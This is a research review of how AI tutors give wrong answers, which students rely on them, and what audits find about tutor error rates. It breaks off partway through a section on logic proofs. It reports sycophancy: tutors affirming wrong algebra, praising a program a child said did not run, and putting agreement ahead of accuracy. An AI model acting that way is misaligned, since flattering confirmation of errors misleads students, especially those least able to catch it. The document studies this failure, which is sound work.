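# Wrong Answers from AI Tutors: Harm to Struggling Students and What Predicts Their Reliance

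## What AI tutors are, who counts as struggling and how reliance is measured

An AI tutor is software that explains, hints or gives feedback to a learner. Most are now chatbots that run on a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting what is likely to come next. General chatbots such as ChatGPT can also do this, and students use them more than dedicated tutors. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, surveyed 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 for *Teens in the AI Era* (2026). Among those who use AI for schoolwork, 68% used general chatbots and 14% used a dedicated tutor. Using chatbots for schoolwork is also common outside the United States. *Student school life and beyond* reports results from the 2025 round of PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds. In the average OECD country, only 14% of students never or almost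 never used AI chatbots for schoolwork, and about one in five used them almost daily.

AI tutors also sometimes explain things wrongly, approve incorrect work and reject correct work. Students who are behind may be less likely to catch these mistakes than students who know the subject, so the errors could do the most harm to those who most need help. Researchers studying this problem do not all define "struggling" or "reliance" the same way.

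*Discerning minds or generic tutors?* (2025), an evaluation of language models that teach by asking questions, includes an algebra example. The model asked a student for the values of n and m, where m = n − 3. The student answered that m was 5 and n was 2, and the model affirmed this. The answer is wrong, because if n is 2 then m is −1. The student may have swapped the letters, since n = 5 and m = 2 fits the equation.

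Two students might have typed that line and received the same praise. One knows that m = n − 3 makes m three less than n. She finds the praise odd, puts 2 in for n, gets −1, and goes back to fix her answer. She has lost perhaps half a minute and trusts the tutor a little less. The other student is not sure what the equation means and was hoping to find out. He takes the praise to mean he was right and carries m = 5 into the next step. If the final result comes out wrong, he has little reason to look for the error in a step the tutor approved. He may even come away believing that m = n − 3 makes m the larger number.

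### Why a fluent reply can be wrong

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text until it is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. They then train it further to follow instructions and give answers people rate highly. When a student asks something, the model receives one long text containing the operator's instructions, any course material and the conversation so far. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. This process doesn't separately check the algebra unless a developer adds a step for that. "Correct, well done" is a very likely thing for a tutor to write after a student's answer, and the model can write it even when the answer is wrong.

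Newer "reasoning" models write out long working before they reply, which gives them a chance to catch mistakes. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) describes hallucination (invented content that reads as fact) and failures of logic as known problems of language models, especially those that do not reason in this way. It also argues that a tutor should not sound authoritative when it has no reason to be sure. This is difficult because a model produces its grammar and its algebra by the same process, and a wrong reply usually looks like a right one. *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025) tested AI feedback on physics problems. The 27 students who received correct feedback rated its correctness at 4.3 out of 5 on average, while the nine who received incorrect feedback rated it at 4.0. With only nine students in one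 group, the comparison could easily miss a real difference, but those students clearly did not think the incorrect feedback was bad.

AI tutors are also prone to sycophancy, which *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) defines as a model's tendency to put agreement with the user ahead of accuracy. A sycophantic tutor may repeat a student's mistake as if it were correct. Operators' instructions may add to this, though the evidence is thinner. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, studied a platform that sent GPT-4 the exam task, the student's solution, the correct solution and the scoring guide, with a standing instruction to "consistently use positive, motivating language". About 7% of the feedback contained an error, even with the correct solution supplied. The study does not establish whether the positive tone contributed to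 these errors.

In a rule-based tutor, by contrast, people write the hints and feedback in advance. The software compares each student step with a list of acceptable steps and common mistakes, then displays the message attached to the match. For the exercise above, an author might store n = 5 and m = 2 as the right answer and attach a note to the swapped pair asking the student to check which letter is which. Such a program will not mark m = 5 correct unless its author made a mistake, in which case every student gets the same wrong message until somebody fixes it. However, a rule-based tutor may reject a correct method that its author did not foresee, and it can do little to help a student who asks a question in his own words.

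Some designs fall in between. The tutor prompts in *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) have slots where designers insert the maths problem, the correct answer and a correct explanation, with separate prompts for right and wrong student answers. If the student is still stuck by the seventh reply, the prompt tells the model to give the answer and explain it step by step. The model therefore only has to word the reply. But something must first judge whether the student's answer is right so that the software can choose a prompt, and language models are weak at this too. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) cites earlier work in which models wrote suitable-sounding feedback but misjudged whether the student's answer was wrong.

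### What counts as a tutor error

A tutor error is a response that is factually wrong, confirms wrong work or rejects right work. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EduWild*, examined chatbots that college teachers had set up themselves, and their codebook has a made-up example of each:

- **Wrong content.** A student asks for the derivative of x³. The chatbot answers 3x (it is 3x²) and confirms 3x when the student repeats it.
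- **Wrong work confirmed.** A student writes 7 × 8 = 54, and the chatbot replies "Exactly right, well done."
- **Right work rejected.** A student gives a valid alternative proof, and the chatbot insists it is incorrect because it differs from the model answer.

AI tutors also sometimes reject correct work, though this error gets less attention than the others. In the physics test, the feedback system marked a correct solution as wrong because the students had drawn their axes in an unconventional direction. The students knew enough to object that their solution was correct and that the choice of axes was implicit in it. Somebody less sure of the physics might have dropped a method that worked.

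An AI tutor can teach badly without saying anything false. Liu and colleagues' codebook lists 29 kinds of failure, and most of them, such as pasting in the full solution before the student has tried or asking four questions at once, involve no false statement. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) also treats factual correctness as only one mark of a good reply, which should address the student's actual misunderstanding and avoid giving away the final answer. Evidence from a trial that an AI tutor harmed students therefore doesn't necessarily show that the tutor's errors caused the harm.

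### Who counts as struggling

A struggling student is one with low prior knowledge, low past achievement or a learning difficulty. These groups overlap only partly, so a finding about one may not hold for another.

Prior knowledge is what a learner knows about the topic before the session, and researchers usually measure it with a pre-test. It is narrow, so an excellent physics student can score zero on a pre-test in game theory. Past achievement is broader and is measured by grades or standardized tests. By this measure, one in five 15-year-olds in OECD countries is a low performer in all three of science, mathematics and reading, up from 16% in 2022 (OECD, 2026).

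Studies usually identify students with learning difficulties by a diagnosis or a school support plan. In the United States these plans are the Individualized Education Program and the 504 plan, which entitle a student to special teaching or adjustments. In the Common Sense Media survey, 22% of teenagers said they had one and a further 24% were unsure, so self-report is a rather imprecise way to find these students. A plan also doesn't measure what a student knows, since someone with dyslexia may be very good at algebra. Other surveys ask whether students find the work hard. Prothero (2026), in *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help*, describes one that singled out children who called maths "pretty or very hard".

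Students who work in a second language are sometimes counted as struggling too, but this calls for more caution because language background is weak evidence of ability. Language could well matter for catching a tutor's errors, since a long explanation in unfamiliar English is harder to check. In the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, 71% of first-generation immigrant students mainly spoke a different language at home from that of the test. Once the analysts accounted for home language and family background, immigrant students outscored their peers in science in 13 education systems.

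Many experiments study adults who are new to a topic in place of struggling pupils. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, recruited 318 university students who had never studied the subject of their lesson, Python or game theory. They also made sure that everyone had the groundwork, meaning basic programming for Python and enough mathematics for game theory. A struggling 14-year-old often lacks that groundwork. Adults are easier to recruit and can consent for themselves. They are a fair model of pupils who don't know a topic, but much less so of pupils who have failed at maths for years and expect to fail again.

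### How researchers measure reliance

Whether a tutor's error harms a student depends partly on how the student responds. The tutor's advice can be right or wrong, and the student can accept or reject it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Student accepts the advice | Student rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

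Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, underreliance means rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, measured all three by giving 50 undergraduates 14 Python problems, each with a recommendation from a chatbot. Eight recommendations were sound, and the researchers had put a mistake into each of the other six. A student's overreliance score was the share of the six bad recommendations they followed, and their underreliance score was the share of the eight good ones they rejected. Their appropriate reliance score was the share of all 14 that they correctly accepted or rejected.

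A student who accepted everything would get 8 out of 14, or 57%, on that last score without having judged anything, and would score higher with a more accurate chatbot. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, describes people who accept everything from an accurate system as merely complying with it. Appropriate reliance in the full sense requires telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly.

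In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on decision-making outside tutoring, appropriate reliance rose although participants got no better at picking out bad advice. The AI's advice was right 75% of the time. As the researchers added more detail and explanation to it, appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9% because participants became readier to accept any advice, right or wrong. Overall, they rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the incorrect advice, so they could tell the two apart only weakly. Accepting all the advice would have given an appropriate reliance score of 75%, higher than any group's.

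In a stricter method, people give their own answer first, then see the advice, then give a final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this sequence and counts overreliance only when someone starts out right, sees wrong advice and switches. This excludes people who would have made the same mistake unaided. But all four outcomes in that scheme begin with a disagreement between the person and the AI, so the measure misses the harm a tutor can do by confirming a student's wrong work, as the tutor did in the algebra exchange.

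Heavy use of a tutor is different from overreliance on it. Suppose a tutor gets 5% of its answers wrong. Anna asks it 100 questions, receives five wrong answers and accepts one of them. Ben asks 20 questions, receives one wrong answer and accepts it. Both end up with one false belief, but Anna's rate of overreliance is 20% and Ben's is 100%, even though she uses the tutor five times as much.

Struggling students who use AI more often probably meet more errors, but a survey of how often they use it doesn't measure whether they are more likely to accept those errors. In the survey Prothero describes, 55% of the AI users who found maths hard used AI for schoolwork every week, against 46% of other AI users. Frequency of use also has no simple relationship with achievement. The OECD found that students who used AI weekly "to help me learn" scored about as well in science as non-users of similar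 family background, while both almost-daily and occasional users scored lower. These are correlations and may mostly reflect who chooses to use AI. A quarter of the American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork sometimes hand in its answer unchanged, but this counts as overreliance only when the answer is wrong.

A student can copy a right answer without learning anything, so it matters whether researchers test students while they have the tutor or after it is taken away. Practice performance is how well a student does with the tutor available. Learning gain is the rise in score from a pre-test to a post-test that the student takes without the tutor. Yi and colleagues measured the two separately by letting one group use GPT during the lesson and the assignment but not the exam. GPT's answers to the Python assignment were almost all correct, so students who copied them could hand in excellent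 work. On the exam, the students who had copied did little better than those who had never had AI. Students chose whether to copy, so this result may partly reflect other differences between those who copied and those who didn't.

An error can also spoil practice without harming learning. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* says a student who catches a tutor's mistake may learn to think more critically, though it considers most false feedback undesirable. Homework marks would not show either effect. Yi and colleagues' exam could detect both, but students took it at the end of a single session of about 100 minutes, so it cannot show what they still knew a week later.

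## Theory: why a wrong answer may cost a struggling student more

A tutor's error does lasting harm only if the student goes on believing it. Struggling students may be more likely to do so because they lack the knowledge to check an answer, and a fluent answer gives them little reason to try. They probably also ask more questions, so they meet more errors. If they accept a false rule, it spoils later work that depends on it. There is fairly good evidence that checking takes knowledge, but much less that a single wrong reply leaves a student with a lasting false rule.

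### From a wrong answer to a false belief

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts*, asked 16 students at a selective high school in Shanghai to find the errors in three pieces of mathematics while thinking aloud. Eight of them were excellent at maths, and most of those had won prizes in a national competition. The other eight were average for the school. One task was a "proof" that 5 is greater than 16, which runs like this:

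1. log(1/4) > log(1/5), which is true.
2. 2 > 1, which is also true.
3. Multiplying the two lines together gives 2 × log(1/4) > 1 × log(1/5).
4. Since 2 × log(1/4) is log(1/16), it follows that 1/16 > 1/5, and so 5 > 16.

The mistake is in multiplying the two inequalities, which works when all the numbers are positive, but these logarithms are negative. The conclusion is absurd, so the students could tell there was an error. All eight excellent students found it, but only two of the average students did. In the other two tasks, where students first had to judge whether the solution was right, all the excellent students and five of the average ones found the error.

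With 16 students, these numbers are rough. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took, so the average students probably didn't give up sooner. The average students were also not really struggling students. Luo and colleagues chose people with a solid grounding in maths because earlier studies had found that low achievers often miss errors and are easily misled.

Unlike the Shanghai students, who knew they were looking for mistakes, a student reading a tutor's reply usually isn't looking for them, and a wrong reply reads as smoothly as a correct one. Herklotz and colleagues checked GPT-4's feedback on a statistics exam and grouped its errors by how easily a student could catch them. In ten replies, GPT-4 made an error that most students would catch, rejecting a correct answer of 0.3021 euros, apparently because the model solution gave it as 30 cents.

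Another error, which turned up 30 times, is much harder to catch. The exam question used a variable called "children in the household", with the value 1 for any children and 0 for none, but GPT-4 treated it as the number of children. A student who follows that reply learns to read the result as the effect of each extra child, when it is the difference between households with and without children. To notice the error, she would have to understand this kind of variable. Herklotz and colleagues worry that convincing errors like this "silently" put wrong ideas into students' minds, though they did not test what students learned from them.

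The survey that Prothero describes suggests that struggling students use AI somewhat more often. They may also be more likely to get a faulty reply each time they ask. Of the 167 faulty replies that Herklotz and colleagues found, 137 were responses to wrong answers. About 11% of the replies to wrong answers were faulty, compared with under 3% of the replies to right ones, perhaps because explaining a mistake takes more working out than approving a correct answer. At those rates, a student who gets 80% of the questions wrong would receive faulty feedback on about 9% of all questions, and a student who gets 20% wrong would receive it on about 4%. However, two of the 38 exam questions produced 64 of the faulty replies, so the pattern may partly reflect which questions students happened to get wrong.

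The harm from accepting a wrong answer depends on what the student does with it. Suppose a pupil asks which is greater, 0.35 or 0.8, and the tutor replies that 0.35 is greater because 35 is greater than 8. If he only wanted that one answer, he loses one mark, but if he learns the rule that longer decimals are greater, he will also put 0.125 above 0.4 and make mistakes in rounding and measurement. The rule will seem to work some of the time, as when he compares 0.45 with 0.3.

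LearnLab, an American research centre on learning, reports experiments in which algebra students took a test of basic concepts. Those who misunderstood the equals sign, or what counts as a term in an expression, were more likely to make errors of that type when they solved problems. But most such misunderstandings probably develop over months of schoolwork, and these experiments don't show that a single reply from a tutor could create one.

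### When the tutor and the student make the same mistake

A tutor can do harm by confirming a false belief the student already holds, as well as by creating a new one. Language models and students make overlapping mistakes, and such confirmation would be rare if their mistakes were unrelated.

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, gave language models 3,202 multiple-choice questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Each question had one right and three wrong options, and at least 50 students had answered it, so the researchers knew which wrong option was the most popular. If a model's errors were unrelated to students' errors, it would make that choice in about a third of its errors. When the models saw all four options and chose a letter, they picked the most popular wrong option in 49% to 59% of their errors. When they instead rated the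 text of each option without seeing the others, the share was only 39% to 44%.

Better models made far fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes were no less like students' mistakes. The smallest model chose the wrong letter on 1,781 questions, and in 52% of those cases it picked the wrong option that students chose most often. The largest model from the same family was wrong on 435 questions and matched students' most common error in 59% of them. The overlap is only moderate, though. In the letter format, the correlation between the probability that the mid-sized and large models gave a wrong option and the share of students who chose it was between 0.28 and 0.37. These were open models from 2024, well behind the ones that run today's tutors, and they were picking options rather than explaining a topic. Today's models would get far fewer of these questions wrong, and their remaining errors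 may or may not resemble students' errors.

A misconception shared by the tutor and a weak student is dangerous because it removes the one check the student can still make. Even if he can't follow the tutor's reasoning, he can compare its answer with the one he expected. If he expects 0.35 to be the greater of two numbers and the tutor answers that they are equal, the mismatch may lead him to ask again or look in his book. But if the tutor also wrongly answers 0.35, the match gives him no such prompt and seems to confirm his mistake.

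Sycophancy adds mistakes that the model would not have made if the student had not first suggested an answer, so the overlap in multiple-choice errors may understate how often tutors and students agree on something false.

### A formula for gains and losses

A simple formula shows how these effects combine. Let *e* be the tutor's error rate, *d* the student's detection rate, *g* the learning she gains from a right answer and *L* the learning she loses from a wrong answer that she doesn't notice. The average value of asking one question is then:

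*V* = (1 − *e*)*g* − *e*(1 − *d*)*L*

The formula adds the gains from right answers and subtracts the losses from wrong answers the student doesn't notice. Errors the student notices count as zero.

For illustration, suppose the tutor is wrong 10% of the time, a right answer adds 1 unit of learning and an unnoticed error removes 2. A strong student who notices 60% of errors gains an average of 0.90 − 0.10 × 0.40 × 2 = 0.82 units per question. A struggling student who notices 15%, the share of planted errors that learners reported in one experiment, gains 0.90 − 0.10 × 0.85 × 2 = 0.73. He gains about a tenth less per question, a rather small difference given that he misses more than twice as many errors.

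The difference in false beliefs is much larger if the struggling student also asks more questions. A strong student who asks 5 questions misses 5 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.2 errors on average. A struggling student who asks 20 misses 20 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 1.7, more than eight times as many, mostly because he asks four times as many questions. He still learns more from the tutor in total, gaining 14.6 units compared with the strong student's 4.1.

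Setting *V* to zero gives the error rate at which the tutor stops being worth using. The gains and losses are equal when (1 − *e*)*g* = *e*(1 − *d*)*L*, which rearranges to:

*e* = *g* / (*g* + (1 − *d*)*L*)

With the same numbers, the strong student breaks even when the tutor is wrong 56% of the time, and the struggling student breaks even at 37%. Few people would keep using a tutor that was wrong that often. But these results depend heavily on the assumed loss, *L*, which is the hardest of the four quantities to measure. If *L* is 10 units because an unnoticed error spoils a whole chapter of later work, the struggling student breaks even at an error rate of about 10.5%, barely above the rate assumed here.

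The table shows the value of one question when a single assumption changes and the rest stay as they were.

| What changes | Strong student (notices 60%) | Struggling student (notices 15%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| An unnoticed error costs 10 instead of 2 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| The tutor errs on 4.3% of her questions and 9.4% of his | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| He gains 1.5 from a right answer instead of 1 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
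| He copies right answers and gains nothing from them | 0.82 | −0.17 |

The error rate is 4.3% for the student who got 20% of the statistics questions wrong and 9.4% for the student who got 80% wrong. These rates roughly double the gap between the two students.

A struggling student may well gain more from a right answer, since he has more to learn from it. A tutor's correct explanation is much like a worked example, a problem with its solution written out step by step. *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma*, a comparison of different kinds of instructional support, cites many studies in which worked examples helped learners, particularly those with little prior knowledge. In the formula, the struggling student needs to gain only 10% more than the strong one from each right answer to draw level with her. So even if struggling students came out ahead in a classroom trial, tutor errors could still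 be hurting them more than anyone else.

The formula treats every error as separate, although two wrong replies about decimals may do less damage than one about decimals and one about fractions. It also doesn't account for the possibility that a teacher may correct the false belief the next morning. Nor does it include the effect of mistakes on trust. A student who notices the tutor's mistake may stop believing its right answers too, which would lower *g* for the students who are good at catching mistakes.

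### Clicking through to the answer

The last row of the table describes a problem older than chatbots. A rule-based tutor usually offers its hints in a fixed order. For the equation 3x + 5 = 20, the first hint might be a question about how to get the x term alone, the next a suggestion to subtract 5 from both sides, and the last an instruction to enter 3x = 15. A pupil can click through all the hints in a few seconds and type in the answer, which researchers call help abuse.

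Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger studied a geometry tutor around 2000 and found that pupils often skipped past the explanatory hints to the one that gave the answer. Ryan Baker and colleagues later looked at pupils who "gamed" a tutor by abusing hints or guessing rapidly until something worked. Pupils who frequently gamed the tutor scored lower on the post-test than pupils with similar prior knowledge who never did. Pupils who started with less knowledge also tended to game more, so those who most needed the explanations were the most likely to skip them.

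This doesn't necessarily mean they were lazy. A hint about isolating the x term is useless to a student who doesn't know what a term is, so it makes sense for that student to click through to the final answer. A student who then studies the answer and works out where it came from has in effect turned it into a worked example.

Counting hints can't distinguish these cases. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief recorded how 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo used a rule-based algebra tutor in 2025. Pupils who weren't warned that the tutor could be wrong asked for an average of 0.75 hints per step, though this varied widely between pupils. Nagashima and colleagues note that frequent requests may be help abuse and don't necessarily mean that pupils are thinking about the help.

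In a rule-based tutor the last hint is almost always right, so a pupil who abuses it loses practice but rarely learns anything false. An AI tutor gives the same pupil answers even faster, but some of them are wrong, and if he isn't reading the explanation he has almost no chance of noticing. But he may not absorb the false rule either, in which case the error lowers his homework mark and does little further damage to his understanding. The formula would then overstate his loss. The student at most risk may be the one who reads carefully, tries to learn the method and doesn't know enough to see that it is wrong.

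### The case that mistakes can teach

The formula counts a noticed error as zero, but finding a mistake can teach a student something. Some teachers and researchers use this in erroneous worked examples, which are written-out solutions with at least one wrong step.

One explanation is cascade theory. *The influence of the order and congruency*, an article on mixing correct and erroneous examples, describes it as a sequence of impasse, reflection and repair. The learner gets stuck because a step doesn't work, thinks about why, and in the best case finds the right step. Correct examples are less likely to cause an impasse. Erroneous examples can also build "negative knowledge", knowing what not to do and why. A pupil who has worked out why 0.35 is not greater than 0.8 is less likely to make that mistake than one who has only seen correct comparisons.

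Booth, Lange and colleagues (2013), in *Using example problems to improve student learning in algebra*, tested worked examples inside a rule-based algebra tutor. Students who explained worked examples alongside their usual practice understood the concepts better than those who only practised. In a second experiment, the researchers compared types of example and found that incorrect ones, alone or mixed with correct ones, may be especially good for conceptual understanding.

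*A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) combined 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct examples or ordinary problem-solving. The average benefit of erroneous examples was small, at 0.136 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 55th percentile. They worked better when the materials explained the error or prompted students to explain it themselves, and a tutor that makes a mistake by accident does neither.

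#### Do low-knowledge students benefit?

The evidence on students with low prior knowledge is mixed, and much of it depends on whether the student has to find the error unaided. A student working unaided has to remember the correct steps, spot the one that doesn't fit, work out why it is wrong and replace it, all at once.

In a field experiment on fractions, 195 sixth-graders reflected on either incorrect or correct examples. The incorrect examples gave pupils more negative knowledge (knowledge of what is wrong). But only advanced pupils learned more about fractions from them, while pupils with low prior knowledge learned more from the correct examples. Similarly, in earlier experiments on probability, students who knew little gained less than others from materials in which they had to find the errors. Highlighting the errors helped these students, while those who knew more could manage without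 it.

In a more hopeful result from 2016, Christina Barbieri and Julie Booth found that worksheets containing mistakes particularly helped eighth-grade algebra students with low prior knowledge. The worksheets showed mistakes by fictitious students, highlighted the key errors and asked what the student should have done instead. What Works Clearinghouse's *Support for Struggling Students in Algebra* (2026), a US government review of the trial, found no statistically significant difference in algebra scores across all 81 students in the comparison between those who had the worksheets and those who solved ordinary problems. The evidence of a benefit for students with low prior knowledge therefore comes from only part of a small sample.

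Mixing in correct examples may help too. *Targeting fraction misconceptions and reducing high confidence errors in an online tutor* (2024) tested students with low prior knowledge and found that a combination of correct and incorrect examples worked better than either alone. However, solving problems with corrective feedback worked just as well as the combination, without showing students any mistakes. This weakens the case that a tutor's errors could be useful.

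Low-knowledge students seem able to learn from an error when somebody points it out and helps them explain it, but there is little evidence that they learn from errors they must find themselves. Students must usually find a tutor's errors themselves, and these errors come from a source they have been taught to treat as an authority.

It is less clear that an unnoticed error harms them. Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, put simple syntax errors and more complex logic errors into example programs for 128 students. Errors that these beginners could spot helped them learn, while errors too hard to spot did not affect learning. This fits the idea that a student must notice a mistake to benefit from it, but it also suggests that *L* may sometimes be close to zero. However, a bug in a program may do less harm than a false rule stated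 outright, because a student can overlook the bug without taking it as a general rule.

Learning from one's own mistakes similarly depends on correcting them. *An integrated model of learning from errors* (Zhang and Fiorella) divides this learning into two phases: the learner first makes an error, then detects and corrects it. Making the error can help by calling up related knowledge, and correcting it helps because the learner compares the wrong answer with the right one and explains the difference. A tutor that confirms wrong work stops this process after the first phase.

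The formula can include what a caught error teaches. If each one is worth *b*, the term *edb* joins the gains:

*V* = (1 − *e*)*g* + *edb* − *e*(1 − *d*)*L*

An error is then better for the student than a right answer only if *db* − (1 − *d*)*L* is greater than *g*. With the earlier numbers, a caught error would have to teach the strong student 3 times as much as a right answer. It would have to teach the struggling student 18 times as much, because he catches so few errors and is set back by the rest. If somebody marks every error, *d* becomes 1 and a caught error only has to teach more than a right answer does. The more successful classroom experiments are roughly like this, so their results don't carry over easily to a chatbot that doesn't detect its own errors and so can't mark them.

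### Where the two theories disagree

Both theories predict that unmarked tutor errors will widen the gap between strong and struggling students. In one, struggling students fall behind because errors mainly mislead, while in the other, strong students pull ahead because errors mainly teach those who catch them. Researchers can't tell which is happening from the gap alone, so they also need a comparison group that receives only correct answers.

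The theories differ more sharply in what they predict when the tutor's errors are labelled. If the harm comes from students failing to notice errors, labels should bring struggling students back up to the level of those who saw only right answers. If explaining a mistake teaches something extra, students who get help with the labelled errors should do better than those who saw only right answers.

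Students' specific mistakes on the post-test may be more informative than their scores. Suppose a tutor has told students that longer decimals are greater. If the error misled them, they should choose 0.35 over 0.8 more often than students who never saw it, and those who knew least at the start should do so most often. If they learned from the error, they should make that choice less often, at least among those who caught it. The theories also differ on which errors are most worrying. Errors that match a common misconception should do the most damage when nobody notices them, but they are also the ones a teacher would pick for an erroneous worked example.

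## Audits of AI tutors: how often they are wrong and what reduces their errors

The formula for a student's gains and losses assumed a tutor that was wrong 10% of the time. In audits, researchers measure the error rate by collecting tutors' replies and checking them. The rates they report range from a few per cent to well over half, partly because some tutors are much worse than others and partly because researchers count different things.

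### How an audit works

An audit starts with a sample of conversations and a codebook that defines each kind of failure and gives an example. Two people separately label some of the same conversations, and the researchers compare the labels to see whether the definitions are clear enough.

Simple percentage agreement is misleading when a failure is rare. If each coder finds an error in 10% of conversations, two coders who labelled at random would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), mostly that nothing was wrong. Researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

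κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Coders who agreed on 95% of those conversations would have a kappa of (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.72.

Liu and colleagues reached about that level in EduWild, their audit of chatbots that college teachers had set up. Two of them labelled 45 conversations, agreeing with a kappa of 0.71, and then settled their disagreements. They gave the codebook to a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its labels matched the settled ones with a kappa of 0.85, and they used it to label the rest. But these figures pool all 29 kinds of failure. If about 10% of conversations contain incorrect content, only four or five of the 45 would have had any, which is too few to show how well the model recognises false statements. It may also miss mistakes that it would make itself.

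In Herklotz and colleagues' statistics exam audit, people did all the checking. One team member, who also grades the real exam, read all 2,389 pieces of feedback, and a second checked only the flagged ones. The second check could remove false alarms but couldn't catch errors the first reader had missed, so the 7% error rate may be too low. But they also flagged anything that might confuse a first-semester student, which pushes the rate up.

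Error rates from different audits are hard to compare, even when the checking is good, because some researchers count conversations with at least one error and others count individual replies. If a tutor gets a share *r* of its replies wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a conversation with *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A tutor that errs in 2.6% of its replies would err in 10% of conversations with four replies and 41% of conversations with twenty.

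The reported error rate depends just as much on what counts as an error. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026) audited a voice tutor that helped children with programming. It found a central factual error in 17% of the tutor's replies, and a further 19% were imprecise or left out something important. Counting both gives an error rate of 36%.

### Chatbots that teachers built

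EduWild, the broadest of these audits, covers 900 conversations that users, mainly students, had with 35 chatbots between February 2025 and July 2026. Teachers had built the chatbots on Playlab, a nonprofit platform, by writing instructions in ordinary language, and most had attached course files. When Liu and colleagues exported the data, 30 of the chatbots ran on Anthropic's Claude models and five on OpenAI's GPT models.

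The chatbots gave incorrect content in 91 conversations (10.1%). In 484 conversations (53.8%), they skipped a step the teacher had asked for, such as an opening check-in or a closing summary, and in 27.1% they gave the student too much material at once. Both failures are separate from incorrect content but could make it harder to catch. A tutor that doesn't ask what a student already knows has less information for choosing the level of its explanation, and a long reply gives a beginner more to check.

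The codebook has separate entries for missed errors, where the chatbot overlooks or approves a student's mistake, and false errors, where it rejects correct work. Neither occurred in more than 10% of conversations, but many of the conversations counted probably contained no student work to judge. Thirteen of the 35 chatbots existed mainly to provide information, such as due dates and syllabus rules, and only eight were mainly for learning. Only four were for science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Because conversations about matters like due dates still count in the total, the error rate per piece of student work could be much higher.

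Five of the chatbots accounted for 56.4% of the conversations. Users were anonymous, so the data can't show whether struggling students received more of the incorrect content.

### Replies to students who make mistakes

In the statistics exam audit, GPT-4 gave feedback on the answers of 70 students who sat a mock exam in January 2024. Its most frequent error, in 34 replies, came on a question about quartiles that relied on a table introduced in the previous question. GPT-4 took its numbers from an earlier table instead. In another 14 replies, it gave one valid formula for the chi-squared statistic but explained a different one. A student who already knew both formulas could sort out the mismatch, but one new to chi-squared would be left with an explanation that didn't fit the formula.

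Newer models would probably avoid many of these errors. But the audit also found that feedback was faulty about four times as often when the student's answer was wrong as when it was right, and later work with other models found the same imbalance.

#### Children learning to program

Jacobs and colleagues studied 23 children aged 9 to 13 at a German secondary school in December 2025. The children were learning to program in Scratch by fitting coloured blocks together. Each child talked to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash through a headset and shared their screen with it. The first task was to make a cartoon cat walk in a square.

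Before the lessons, one of the researchers tested the tutor alone in a quiet room. The researcher put 24 typical mistakes into Scratch projects, described each problem to the tutor and asked follow-up questions until the program worked. The tutor missed an existing error in 15.7% of the replies where errors were at issue, compared with 61.5% when the children used it.

| | Researcher's test | Children's lessons |
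|---|---|---|
| Missed an existing error (of replies where errors were at issue) | 15.7% | 61.5% |
| Gave an incorrect instruction | 7.3% | 19.7% |
| Made a central factual error | 15.3% | 17.0% |
| Helped the learner make progress | 76.6% | 53.2% |

The share of replies with a central factual error hardly changed, so the tutor's general knowledge of Scratch was probably about the same in both settings. With the children, though, it was much worse at identifying what was wrong with the program. The researcher knew where each mistake was and opened with a clear description of the problem, while the children spoke a median of six words at a time, and their most frequent utterance was "yes". One child complained to someone else in the room that the tutor praised the program even after being told that it didn't run properly.

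This matters for struggling students because they are often the least able to describe what has gone wrong. An audit that uses clear, well-informed questions may therefore underestimate the errors these students encounter. The comparison isn't a clean test of that idea, though, because Google had updated the model between the two phases, the classroom was noisier, and Jacobs and colleagues didn't compare children with different levels of knowledge. A "missed" error could also be a reply that was true but was about another part of the program.

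The tutor gave about 51 replies about the task per child in the 45-minute working period, and nearly nine of them had a central factual error. 98% of the replies sounded natural and were clearly audible, so the tutor's voice gave the children little sign that an answer was wrong.

#### Steps in a logic proof

A student's step can be right, wrong, or right but unusual, and a tutor needs to tell these apart. Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, tested this with proofs in propositional logic, where a student derives a conclusion from given statements by a fixed set of rules. Because there are only 15 rules, a computer can list every valid next step. The researchers used such a list to sort steps into three groups:

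- **Optimal steps** are valid and bring the proof closer to its conclusion.
- **Valid alternatives** follow the rules but don't shorten the proof.
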